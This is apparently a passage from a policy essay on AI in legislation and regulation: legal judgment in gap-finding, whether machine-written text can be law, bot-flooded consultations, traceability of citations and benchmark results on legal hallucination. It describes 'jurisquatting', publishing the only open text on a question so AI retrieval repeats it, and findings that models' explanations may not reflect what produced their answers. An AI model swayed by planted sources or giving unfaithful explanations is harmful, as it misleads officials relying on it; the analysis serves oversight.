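Finding a contradiction between two rules takes legal judgment as well as comparison. In the earlier example, the food regulation requires fridges below 8 degrees and a newer health regulation requires 5. A program can find the two numbers and put them side by side, which is epistemic work, but whether the rules contradict each other is a legal question. A café that keeps its fridge at 4 degrees obeys both, so there is no contradiction in the strict sense, and a lawyer might say that the newer rule has replaced the older one.

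A reported gap can be even harder to judge. Palmirani (2025) points out that norms are sometimes vague on purpose, to leave room for flexibility and interpretation. If the Food Act requires market stalls to keep food "suitably cool" and gives no temperature, a tool might flag an omission, but Parliament may have wanted inspectors to judge each stall by the weather and the type of food. The tool can report that the Act gives no temperature, but calling this a defect assumes that the Act should give one.

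*Ranking which gaps matter.* Here the judgment is easy to miss because the output looks like arithmetic. Suppose the tool finds three gaps in food law and estimates their yearly effects correctly:

| Gap | People made ill | Deaths | Cost to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature limit for market stalls | 2,000 | 0 | €1 million |
| No allergen rule for care-home kitchens | 60 | 3 | €0.2 million |
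| No rule on who pays for spoiled deliveries | 0 | 0 | €40 million |

The stalls come first if the ministry ranks by illness, the care homes if it ranks by deaths, and the deliveries if it ranks by cost. A combined score needs a weight for each column, and choosing the weights means balancing public interests, a task Zamboni reserves for the legislature. Rangone and Megale make the same point about impact assessments, where technical staff already make discretionary choices such as how to value a human life. They say people should tell the AI how to weigh such factors. The ministry could also have the tool show the table without a ranking, or let the minister change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

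*Drafting the solution* involves the most judgment. Somebody has to choose between 5 and 8 degrees, which means weighing fewer infections against the price of new fridges. Other choices lie in small words, such as whether an inspector "must" or "may" fine. The model's task is mostly clerical if the minister has already made these choices and asks only for the amendment's wording, but if she asks it to "fix the fridge problem", the model makes them all.

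Zamboni supports his distinction by arguing that legislation creates a future, while AI relies on information about the past. This is a fair warning about data. Rangone and Megale similarly say that AI that relies on historical data may underestimate new businesses and new risks. For example, a ministry would learn little about delivery-only kitchens from ten years of restaurant inspections. But human drafters also learn from past laws, and a model can generate a rule that no country has tried. The stronger reason for leaving judgment to parliament is that voters can remove its members, and this would hold even if a model predicted the future better than those members did.

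### Where the line is hard to draw

Rangone and Megale sort the uses of AI in law-making into three groups. "Core" uses are part of the decision itself and include drafting, searching for inconsistencies and analysing consultation replies. "Quasi-core" uses, such as impact assessment and grouping similar amendments, are borderline. "Ancillary" uses, such as transcription and translation, only support the work.

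Their classification differs from Zamboni's. They treat a search for inconsistencies as core because of what may follow from it, whereas it seems to fall among the tasks he permits, since it is mostly comparison. Grouping amendments can hide important differences, even though it looks like filing. If one amendment says inspectors "may" close a kitchen and another, otherwise identical, says they "must", a committee that votes on them as a group would miss the main difference.

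They also put summaries of bills in the ancillary group, which seems too generous. A member of parliament who votes on 30 bills in a week may read little except the summaries. If a summary leaves out the clause on closing kitchens, she cannot object to that clause. Comparing and summarising both require choosing what is important, and a more accurate model would still have to choose.

Zamboni's distinction is therefore more useful for checking each step than for sorting whole tools. At each step, an official can ask whether the output depends on a preference about what the law should achieve and, if so, who chose that preference. For the ranking of gaps, it might have been a minister, a supplier's programmer or nobody in particular, and the strict view is most persuasive in the last two cases.

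### Can a text without an author be law?

A more radical objection is that a machine cannot write law, because law needs an author who means something by it. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an ordinance that the city's 35-member council had just adopted. He had typed a 49-word request. He told nobody at the time because he thought his colleagues would otherwise refuse to vote on the ordinance. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) use the case to ask whether such a text can count as law.

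Rabanos and Spaić first set out the argument that a language model cannot make law. Many legal philosophers regard law as an artefact, something that people make intentionally for a purpose. Joseph Raz, one of the most influential of them, holds that an authority creates law only through an act that expresses its intention to create that law. He also thinks that interpreting legislation means looking for what its makers intended. According to Rabanos and Spaić, a language model has no intentions. If Raz is right, its output is not law, and there is no intention behind it for a judge to look for.

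Perhaps the model can borrow an intention from the person who uses it. To test this, Rabanos and Spaić distinguish three kinds:

- *Type intention* is the intention to make a certain kind of thing, such as a law.
- *Token intention* is the intention to make this particular law, with this content.
- *Causal intention* is the intention to change how people behave.

Rosário wanted a law (a type intention) and wanted it to have an effect (a causal intention), but he did not choose the words, so they lacked a token intention. If AI had only done research for a human drafter, most of the text would have had all three intentions, although passages taken from the AI's output might still have lacked a token intention. If a future system made laws with no human request, all three would be missing.

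Rabanos and Spaić then reject the premise that law needs an author's intention. The Swedish philosopher Karl Olivecrona described legal rules as "independent imperatives", which work because they have gone through a formal procedure and carry the label of law, regardless of what anyone intended. Francesca Poggi, an Italian legal philosopher, accepts that a legislature can intend to approve a text, but argues that nobody can identify a shared intention to give it one particular meaning. Readers supply the meaning and assume that a lawmaker intended it.

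Rabanos and Spaić conclude that AI output *can* be law if it functions as law, but leave open whether people *should* accept it. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules, adopts it and settles disputes by it for some time. Then a member discovers that cats walking on typewriters produced the sentences and that a person collected the ones that made sense. He announces that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong, because the tribe's use of the book as law is enough to make it law.

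This is a convincing answer to the claim that machine-written law is impossible. The council had adopted the ordinance, so it would be odd to say that it stopped being law when Rosário revealed where the words came from. But the missing token intention can still cause practical problems. Suppose the rule says that fridges must stay below 5 degrees "while in use", and a café owner switches hers off at night with food inside. A court might check the explanatory note for the purpose of "in use". If the model wrote the note as well, it records a purpose only if somebody read it and agreed. The court could still decide from the wording and the aims of the Food Act, as courts do with statutes whose drafters died long ago, but it would have less evidence of the rule's purpose.

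### The reply that staff already write the bills

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that legislators have always voted on texts that other people wrote. Ministry lawyers, committee staff and sometimes lobbyists draft the clauses, and many members never read them all. If a law is valid when an unelected lawyer chose the words "while in use", it is hard to see why it should be invalid if a model generated them.

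The reply is right about validity because, on Poggi's account, the members need only intend to approve the text under the agreed procedure. The comparison also weakens any claim that AI brings unelected influence into a process that had none. A parliament with a small staff may depend on the ministry's own lawyers to explain what a bill does, and AI could help it find problems that the ministry did not mention.

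The comparison is weaker when someone has to account for the wording. A committee can ask the drafter why she wrote "in use" rather than "switched on", and she may remember that the fridge makers asked for it. A model can also produce a reason when asked, but that reason may have played no part in producing the wording. If no official considered the phrase, nobody can say whose interest it served.

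The drafter also works for the institution, which can train, promote or dismiss her. A ministry has less control over a commercial model. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that outages, sudden changes to a model or pressure from its supplier could all change decisions if AI became central to the democratic process. Human drafters also tend to make different mistakes from one another. If 20 ministries used the same model, and it habitually wrote "may" where ministers wanted to impose a duty, the same error could enter 20 bodies of law.

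In 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill drafted with help from ChatGPT, with a clause attributing any errors to its human authors. This assigns responsibility but does not show that they considered each choice. It would be more useful to require every AI-assisted draft to come with a short list of the policy choices in it and the person who made each one. An official who had to put her name next to "exempts market stalls" would have a reason to check whether the draft should exempt them.

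### Flooded consultations

Another of Zamboni's tests is whether AI use fits with participatory democracy. Governments consult the public partly to learn what the drafters have missed, which is harder if they cannot tell who is speaking.

The clearest case of flooding is a British consultation on tobacco and vaping in 2023. The health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). Nearly all the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported them. If officials had counted every response, support would have fallen to about 19%, assuming that every genuine respondent answered the question.

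The attempt failed. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* reports that officials noticed the entries came at high frequency from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording. The officials excluded them, and a ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025. The researchers from the universities of Edinburgh and Bath could not establish who organised the campaign.

There is little evidence that the "AI bots" in the headlines used AI. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* reports that the bots gave only multiple-choice answers, which a simple script can do. The case proves large-scale automated flooding but does not show that a language model wrote anything. Today's models could easily give each fake respondent a different story, so a search for repeated wording would catch fewer of them.

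A California case had a less certain outcome. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). After publication, the company's chief executive said that AI had not written the emails, but he would not explain how the company produced them.

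Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent anything. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of falsely attributed comments could be from about 15% to 95%. The district never definitively concluded that AI had written the comments.

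Whether the emails changed the vote is also uncertain. Insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* reports that Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored interview that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Klink has an interest in saying so. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions other pressures on the board. A US attorney had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs.

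In the San Francisco area, ten people told a newspaper that they had not written letters sent in their names about another air-pollution rule. The business group behind that campaign also denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). False comments are older than language models. Techdirt's *The Patent Troll Lobby Set Up An AI-Powered Comment Creator* (2023) reports that the US communications regulator received millions of them, some in the names of dead people, during its consultation on net neutrality.

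The same article also describes a lobby group that gave its members an AI tool to help them write to the US patent office. If a real inventor reads the letter, agrees with it and sends it, the letter does not cause the harm that comes from pretending people spoke when they did not. The tool may also help people who write badly.

California's new law, SB 1159, mostly follows this distinction. According to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), from January 2027 people may still use AI to request public records, as long as the volume is consistent with ordinary human participation. The law forbids knowingly using AI to make it look as if a real person had contacted an agency. That ban would not have covered the two air-quality campaigns if, as their organisers say, they did not use AI.

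Stricter identity checks would catch more fakes but might also put off real people. Agencies could reduce the incentive for fraud by treating a consultation as a search for arguments. Twenty thousand copies of one objection would then count as one objection. Someone would still have to read a flood of different arguments, which is a reason to use AI for reading as well.

### When AI summarises the replies

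Suppose 1,000 people respond to the fridge rule. Restaurants send 600 letters about the cost of new fridges, and 40 food banks explain that donated food arrives warm and needs two hours to cool. A program might put all 640 under "cost and practical concerns". The minister would read that most people object to the expense, and might offer a subsidy. But the food banks wanted an exception, and without one they would still be breaking the law every morning. If each theme linked to the original letters, someone who followed the links could discover this.

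Rangone and Megale list this loss of detail among the risks of grouping replies. They add that a badly formed group can make a minority opinion look like the majority's, and that people who learn how the system works might write their replies to manipulate it. They report no case in which a faulty summary changed a law. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes and sentiment are accurate, and that governments should disclose when they use such tools.

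Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, cites the news outlet Rapporteur, which reports that members of the European Parliament increasingly use AI to write their questions and that EU institutions allegedly use it to answer them. The Parliament's translators have found references to non-existent laws in texts that members drafted, and its legal service has sometimes spent days investigating claims from members who used AI.

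### Sources written for the machine

A person may be able to influence an official's AI without contacting the official, by publishing the only accessible text on a question. This can work because retrieval systems answer from the texts they find. Charlotin uses the term "jurisquatting" for publishing on an unsettled legal question before anyone else, with AI readers in mind.

His example comes from France's budget crisis. No government there has ever adopted a budget by ordinance, and it is unclear whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council could review one. Most of the scholarly debate is behind paywalls, but Denys de Béchillon, a well-known constitutional lawyer, wrote a freely available blog post in favour of the Council of State. When Charlotin put the question to AI models, they relied heavily on that post and often gave the same answer. Some described the debate as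 open, especially if he asked in French. In most of his attempts they also cited a post that reached the opposite conclusion, but they rarely used its argument.

Charlotin's trials show that one open text can dominate the answer to a new legal question, but not that anyone planted the text. De Béchillon may simply have wanted to explain his opinion to the public, and Charlotin says the boundary between a helpful contribution and manipulation is hard to find. He also doesn't report that any official relied on such an answer. The idea that planted texts change a government's legal advice is still conjecture, though planting one would take little effort and be difficult to prove.

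Traceability gives limited protection here because the citations are genuine and lead to a real expert's argument. An official would have to ask which sources the model lacked, and a ministry could help by giving its system access to the paywalled journals. Officials need the same caution with the ministry's own publications. Charlotin notes that models trained to prefer authoritative sources may give extra weight to a government FAQ. An official who asks whether the ministry's practice is lawful could then get an answer that cites and repeats the ministry's own opinion.

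## Whether an output can be traced to its legal basis

An official who follows a citation to a real text by a real expert can still come away with the wrong answer, as Charlotin's French budget example showed. The rule that every output must point to a legal provision is therefore only as useful as what a reader can verify after following the link. Full traceability takes five checks:

1. *Existence:* the cited provision exists.
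2. *Date:* it was in force, in the cited wording, on the relevant date.
3. *Support:* it supports the claim.
4. *Influence:* it actually led the system to the output.
5. *Completeness:* the system left out no contrary provision or judgment.

### One finding through all five checks

Suppose a city's AI system flags a food truck owner for allegedly selling soup without a licence at a market on 14 March 2026, contrary to section 21(2) of the Food Act.

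An official opens the Act and confirms that the subsection exists. It forbids selling hot food from a vehicle in a public place without a licence. But Parliament did not add vehicles until 1 July 2026. In March the subsection covered only stalls, so the owner had done nothing wrong, and the finding is incorrect because it relies on wording that was not yet in force.

If she had sold the soup in August, the official would next check whether the provision supports the output. Soup is hot food unless it was served cold, but the market also has to be a public place, and the Act may define that term in another section.

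Whether the cited subsection influenced the finding is harder to judge. The system might have applied the subsection to the facts, or it might have learned from thousands of texts about other cities that food trucks need licences and then searched for a section to cite. The official would see the same finding in both cases. If Parliament abolished the licence and the system kept flagging trucks, that would point to the second explanation. The citation would also hide the real reason if the system had singled out this truck because of the owner's foreign surname.

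A finding is complete only if it accounts for any law that counts against it. For example, section 30 might exempt people who trade on fewer than ten days a year, or a court might have ruled that a market on private land is not a public place. Either would make the finding wrong, even if it had passed every other check.

Anyone with a dated copy of the Act can test existence, date and support in a few minutes. Testing influence requires access to the system, and testing completeness requires searching the rest of the law.

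### Provisions that do not exist

In 2024 a Stanford team tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval, including some that their suppliers marketed as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries (cited in Demir 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). People still quote these figures, but they come from tests of products that are now more than two years old.

The strongest models have since almost stopped inventing statutory provisions. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked 33 models about Thai court cases and checked the sections they cited against the country's statute book. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The weakest model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53%. A ministry that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to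 keep drafts secret, may therefore still get citations to provisions that don't exist.

Models do worse with court judgments. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of false case citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), even the strongest of 21 models scored below 7 out of 100 when it had to supply case citations from memory. Models probably do worse with judgments partly because there are far more of them than statutory sections, and most appear in few other texts.

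A government holds the official text of its statutes, so ordinary software can look up every cited section and reject any output that cites an invented one. The same method works for judgments only if the database is complete. The free American database that Liu and colleagues used lacks many real cases, and one of their AI checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 66% of the genuine citations it could not find there.

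### Real provisions that do not support the claim

A real citation attached to the wrong claim is harder to catch than an invented citation. According to Demir, one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

The most direct help for a reader is a system that copies the exact words it relies on and links to them. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built one for public consultations and ran it on 4,322 replies to the European Commission about a planned Digital Fairness Act:

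1. Software converts PDF attachments to text and splits them into paragraphs. Short replies from the web form stay whole.
2. A formula scores each paragraph by its length and its share of letters and digits. The system skips those that look like noise and records which ones it skipped.
3. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, names the topics in each remaining passage. For every topic it must copy at least one quotation exactly.
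4. Software and people merge topics that mean nearly the same thing. This reduced 1,458 new labels to 224.
5. A dashboard links each topic to the quotation, the paragraph and the original reply.

The run produced 20,951 quotations, and 99.1% of them matched the source exactly or nearly exactly. A matching program can find the other 190 or so without a person reading anything.

The matching test proves that somebody wrote the words, but it doesn't check whether they belong under the topic. Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet evaluated the quality of the topics. They found that most of the serious errors occurred before the text reached the language model, for example when the scanner read across two columns instead of down them. The scoring formula works poorly on tables and short recommendations, where organisations often put their main demand.

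A second AI can check whether a text supports a claim, but it is better at detecting claims that the text contradicts than claims that the text doesn't address. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about recent decisions by New York's highest court. The models were given the full text of the decisions and had to mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found in the decision. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it had also been used in building the test. On average, the models marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. For the unaddressed claims, the rate ranged from under 4% to almost 50% across models.

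Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had AI agents search for them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the errors it reported were real. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 63% and raised far fewer false alarms. Newer models have overtaken both, but anyone who sets up such a checker will still have to weigh missed errors against false alarms.

Sometimes the right answer is that none of the available provisions supports the claim, as with the restaurant inspection fee that the Food Act does not mention. Demir tested whether language models could identify such cases, using questions in which a model reads a passage from a US judgment and picks the earlier ruling that the passage cites. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one and made "none of these" the right answer. Six language models still picked a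 ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions.

Most of the language models tested were small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems. But an agency that wants to check 200,000 regulations will be tempted to use cheap models. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these picked a wrong ruling in 30% of the questions that had no right answer, and picked nothing in 26% of the questions that had one. The best language model's wrong citations fell by half when its answer was accepted only if a decision model chose the same ruling. The remaining questions would go to a person.

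### The text in force on the day

Checking the date requires old versions of the law as well as the current one. A permanent identifier gives each provision, and each version of it, its own address, so a citation to section 21(2) can link to the March version or the July version, whichever applies. Britain, Australia and Canada publish their statutes as they stood on past dates. The international standard Akoma Ntoso gives software a common way to label the parts of a legal text.

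Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that half cite at least one provision that has since changed. For the Supreme Court, the share was 67%.

In one of its cases, decided in 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the statute did not list siblings as heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model given the current text answered that the sister was first in line. The same model agreed with the court when given the old text, and it cited the correct section number both times.

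Akarajaradwong and colleagues then measured this across 13 models that anyone can download. They gave each model the sections the court had applied, either in the wording of the time or in today's, and graded the answers out of ten by the standard of the Thai bar examination. Today's wording lowered scores by 0.45 points on average where an amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, but did not lower them where it had changed only the phrasing. Scores for citing the right sections barely changed in either case, so a test that checks only section numbers would miss the error. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they examined grades whether a model used the right version of the law.

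Software can do most of the work of finding the right version of a law. In the Thai search experiment, a program removed every version that was not in force on the chosen date before the model saw any text, so the model did not have to select versions by date. Somebody still has to choose that date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used the date of each judgment, but Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge has to apply the version in force when the events happened, unless a transitional provision changes that. In the food truck example, the relevant date is the day of the sale, not the day an official signs the fine.

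Old rules can also remain in the current text of a law. Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to claims from before October 2000. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that STARA, a Stanford research tool, gave this formula as the way Michigan calculates benefits, even though its answer quoted the cut-off date. Limiting the search to the current version of the code would not have prevented the error, because the section is still in force.

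### Programs that print the rules they used

Logic programs, a type of rule-based program, are much older than today's language models. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), wrote one for the statute that defines who is a British citizen. The Act suited the method because so much of it consists of definitions. The licensing rule would look roughly like this:

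```
licence_needed(seller) if              [section 21(2)]
    sells_hot_food(seller)
    and sells_from_vehicle(seller)
    and in_public_place(seller)
    and not exempt(seller)

exempt(seller) if                      [section 30]
    trading_days(seller) < 10
```

The program can print that the owner needs a licence under section 21(2) because she sold hot food from a vehicle in a public place, and that it found no exemption under section 30. These are the rules the program ran, so it passes the influence check, which a language model on its own does not.

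The printed grounds still need careful reading. The 1986 program treated anything it could not prove as false, and it asked the user about vague terms such as "good character", according to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing. Sergot and colleagues thought it acceptable to treat unproven facts as false where a statute lists every case it covers. In the licensing example, however, the program finds no exemption if nobody enters the number of trading days, so an owner who trades twice a year could be fined because a box on a form was left empty. When an official answers "yes" to a vague term such as "public place", the printout records the answer but not the reason for it.

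The rules in the program may also misstate the law. Writing them by hand is slow, so researchers now have a language model write the first version. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tests this approach on Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. PROLEG is a logic language that was designed for lawyers to read and keeps general rules separate from their exceptions.

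A customised version of ChatGPT-5 turned the article into if-then rules and then into code. Lawyers reviewed the rules, and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code. The team ran a sample case in which a bank had collected customer data with consent, partly for marketing. One customer withdrew his consent, but the bank wanted to keep using his data. Under the program's rules, the bank could not do this, and the program printed a diagram showing which conditions were met and which were not.

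The lawyers found several errors in the model's rules, and some would have changed the outcome of real cases:

- Article 7 tells readers to consider, *inter alia* (among other things), whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to unnecessary processing. The model dropped "inter alia" and turned one factor into an automatic bar.
- It narrowed "vital interests" to interests essential for life or physical integrity.
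- It added a condition about an "EU legal mandate" that appears nowhere in the article.

The team tested one article with one fixed prompt and did not calculate an error rate, so the experiment shows what kinds of mistakes to look for but not how common they are. All of these mistakes would have appeared in a neat diagram with a reference to Article 6. An expert has to compare each rule with the statute only once per version of the law, whereas an official has to read every answer a language model gives.

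Other projects divide the work in a similar way to the "sandwich" used by Jersey's drafting office. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), a language model translates the tax statute and the taxpayer's details into a logic program, and a separate solver calculates the tax. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) instructs the model to separate the facts a user supplies from the conclusions and to reduce each fact to true or false. This makes the record easy to follow, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether lukewarm soup counts as hot food.

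Pairing a model with a solver doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. According to *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), language models that reason on their own have the highest scores on a standard set of tax questions. Its scores come from models as old as DeepSeek-R1, which got 92% of the yes-or-no questions right, and current models are stronger. A government may therefore have to choose between a system that is right slightly more often and one that can prove how it reached its answer. For decisions about fines or benefits, the system that can prove its answer is usually better, because the person affected can find any faulty step.

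Logic programs are also well suited to looking for contradictions, because anyone can reproduce a conflict between two rules. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) applies this idea to section 121 of the US tax code.

### Why a correct citation does not explain the answer

A language model generates both the answer and the citation, and the cited source may not be the reason for the answer. Demir and Canbaz found an example of this among the 27 claims that at least six of their seven models got wrong. One court decision mentioned only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, while the claim described the case as one of leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that offence, but the decision never described it in those words. Most of the models still marked the claim as supported, apparently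 using law from their training data to supply what the decision left out.

A lawyer might do the same, and in this case she would be right. Relying on remembered law becomes dangerous when that law is out of date or belongs to another country. The food-truck system would then report a breach of a repealed licensing rule and link to the closest matching section.

The Thai experiments give mixed evidence on whether models base their answers on the legal text they receive. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of ten without any legal text and 7.78 with a search tool. It could have answered most questions without the sections it fetched, so a citation may only confirm what the model would have answered anyway. But the 13 smaller models did worse when given today's wording of a rule that had changed. Nothing else about the question differed, so the supplied text must have influenced them.

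These experiments compared models' answers under different conditions but did not examine the explanations that models write. They are therefore only indirect evidence on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what really produced the answer. They do show that an agency should not assume an explanation is faithful. If a model can mark a claim as supported by a text that never mentions it, a fluent explanation of how the text led to the conclusion is very weak evidence that it did.

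An agency can run its own test by giving the system an altered Food Act in which food trucks need no licence and checking whether it still flags the truck. If it does, the system has relied on law it learned in training instead of the text it was given. Repeating the test with 100 altered provisions would show how often this happens, and the agency could publish the rate. The rate would describe how the system usually behaves but could not prove what caused a particular flag.

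Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually make it possible to trace an output to its legal basis. A November 2026 column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that Anthropic's researchers have published maps of how a model arrives at an answer. It also reports that a researcher at the company Goodfire found that nearly nine in ten neurons in one model did a single identifiable job. The columnist, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, hopes that such methods will show which passages of a judgment a model relied on. Nobody has yet shown this for legal findings, and a ministry that rents a commercial model usually cannot look inside it.

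The influence check may not matter much for many uses. An official who has read section 21(2), checked the exemptions and agreed that the owner needed a licence can give those as the reasons for the fine, however the system reached its conclusion. The check matters most when the system chooses whom to investigate, because the official never sees the trucks it did not select.

### Law that the search never reached

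A system can look for contrary law by following links between provisions. In a legal graph, each provision is a point and each cross-reference is a line. A system that fetches section 21(2) can follow the lines to the definition of "public place" and to the exemption in section 30, even if neither contains the word "licence".

The graph helps only if somebody has recorded the link. In the PROLEG experiment, the model found the articles of the GDPR that deal directly with consent but missed Article 22 on automated decisions and Article 49 on transfers abroad, which also involve consent. Some relationships between laws also depend on their legal status. Linna and Linna point out that a special law generally displaces a general one, and that treaties and the constitution rank above statutes. If a Festivals Act had its own licensing rules, section 21(2) might not apply to the truck, even if neither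 Act mentioned the other.

The most thorough test of completeness, from Stanford, uses tables of every state's unemployment insurance rules, which US Labor Department lawyers take more than six months to compile. Afane and colleagues turned these tables into 1,647 yes-or-no questions and put them to two commercial products and to STARA, a system that some of the researchers had helped to build. STARA adds definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each piece of text before a language model reads it.

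| System | Accuracy | Share of the existing rules it found |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the lawyers' tables | 92% | 89% |

Westlaw's product found most of the rules because it answered "yes" so often, which also produced 596 false alarms. The last row needs an explanation. STARA had reported 181 rules that were missing from the official tables. Afane and colleagues read the statutes and found that 135 of these were real rules that the government's lawyers had overlooked. They did not correct the commercial products' scores in the same way, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But on three questions where they checked all the systems, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were correct.

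The result supports using AI to find laws that people miss. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) presents the tool as helping offices such as San Francisco's City Attorney find requirements that slow government down.

STARA still missed 69 rules. Some had unusual wording, so a keyword filter removed them before they reached the language model. Others, in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, were in regulations or official guidance, and the tool searched only statutes. It also cited provisions that did not support its findings, such as a Michigan provision on sharing information that it cited as a power to deduct food-stamp debts from benefits. SweetREX had a similar but narrower gap in coverage, since it received only the statutes that each regulation named as its authority.

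The newest models also miss relevant sections. With a search tool, the commercial models in the Thai test cited between 69% and 88% of the sections that the court had relied on. An official cannot tell whether a missing section contradicts the output without finding it. The models also cited many sections that the court had not used, which would give the official more to read.

Some binding law appears in no statute or regulation. In the 1997 Vishaka case, India's Supreme Court set guidelines on sexual harassment at work that bound every employer in the country. Parliament did not pass an Act on the subject until 2013. The Mint column points out that for 16 years those duties existed only in the judgment, so a compliance system that had indexed every regulation in force would have missed them.

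If an Indian ministry had asked such a system in 2005 whether employers had to deal with complaints of harassment, the system would have found no provision and reported a regulatory gap. That conclusion would have been wrong even if every citation in the report had been genuine, current and accurate. The traceability rule could even have made things worse, because if every output must point to a provision, a system that correctly reported the Vishaka duties would have broken the rule. The detailed duties were in a judgment. The rule should therefore require every output to point to a legal source, and judgments should count as sources.

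Adding judgments is difficult because courts can change the law without changing its text, for example by reading a new requirement into section 21(2). According to a Mint columnist, Indian compliance companies employ large numbers of people to enter such duties by hand. The columnist would not rely on language models for this until they give the same answer every time. That is reasonable, since half of Lexis+ AI's answers on 24 test questions changed when Afane and colleagues asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. But a model that answers consistently can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues note that the free American database does not show whether a later court has overruled a judgment, so even a complete collection of cases would not be enough.

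### Which checks governments can meet now

| Method | Existence | Date | Support | Influence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with exact quotations | Yes, if software compares them with the source | Only with dated texts | A person can check quickly | No | No |
| Identifiers and dated versions | Yes | Yes, once somebody has chosen the date | No | No | No |
| Graph of linked provisions | Yes, for provisions in the graph | Only with dated texts | No | No | Partly, through recorded links |
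| Logic program | Yes, if each rule names its source | Only if people keep it up to date | Experts check each rule once | Yes | Only among the rules in the program |
| Language model with a logical reasoner | As for a logic program | As for a logic program | Experts must check the translation | Yes for the reasoning, no for the translation | Only among the rules in the program |

Governments can already use ordinary software and a dated statute book to check that a cited section of a statute or regulation exists and that the quoted wording was in force on the relevant date. There is little excuse for a system that shows an official an invented section or quotes today's wording in a case from last year. A country without dated texts would have to build a collection of them first, which would be useful to lawyers and the public even if the AI project failed.

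A person still has to read the provision to confirm that it supports the finding. AI checkers can sort the findings and send the doubtful ones to a lawyer first, but in the tests, models accepted too many unsupported claims. Exact quotations shorten the reading. If each finding takes three minutes, one lawyer can check about 150 in a working day, which is enough for one bill but not for a national rulebook.

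Only a logic program fully meets the influence check, and only for rules clear enough to encode. An agency that uses a language model can test whether the model's answers change when provisions are altered, and publish the results. It should not present the model's explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

Nobody can guarantee a complete search, and the Labor Department's lawyers did not achieve one. A system can at least record which statutes, regulations and judgments it searched, up to what date, and which passages it skipped. If it reports "No legal basis found in the Food Act and its regulations as of 1 August" rather than just "No legal basis", an official can check the claim and extend the search.

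As most governments word it, the rule requires much less than this. An output can meet the requirement that it "points to the legal provision it rests on" just by naming a section that exists.

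## Whether a flag stays only a flag

A finding can cite the right section and version of a law and still be wrong that someone broke it. Under the rule that AI may flag but not penalise, that person's protection depends on how often flags are wrong and on what an agency does after receiving one.

### How many flagged firms are in breach

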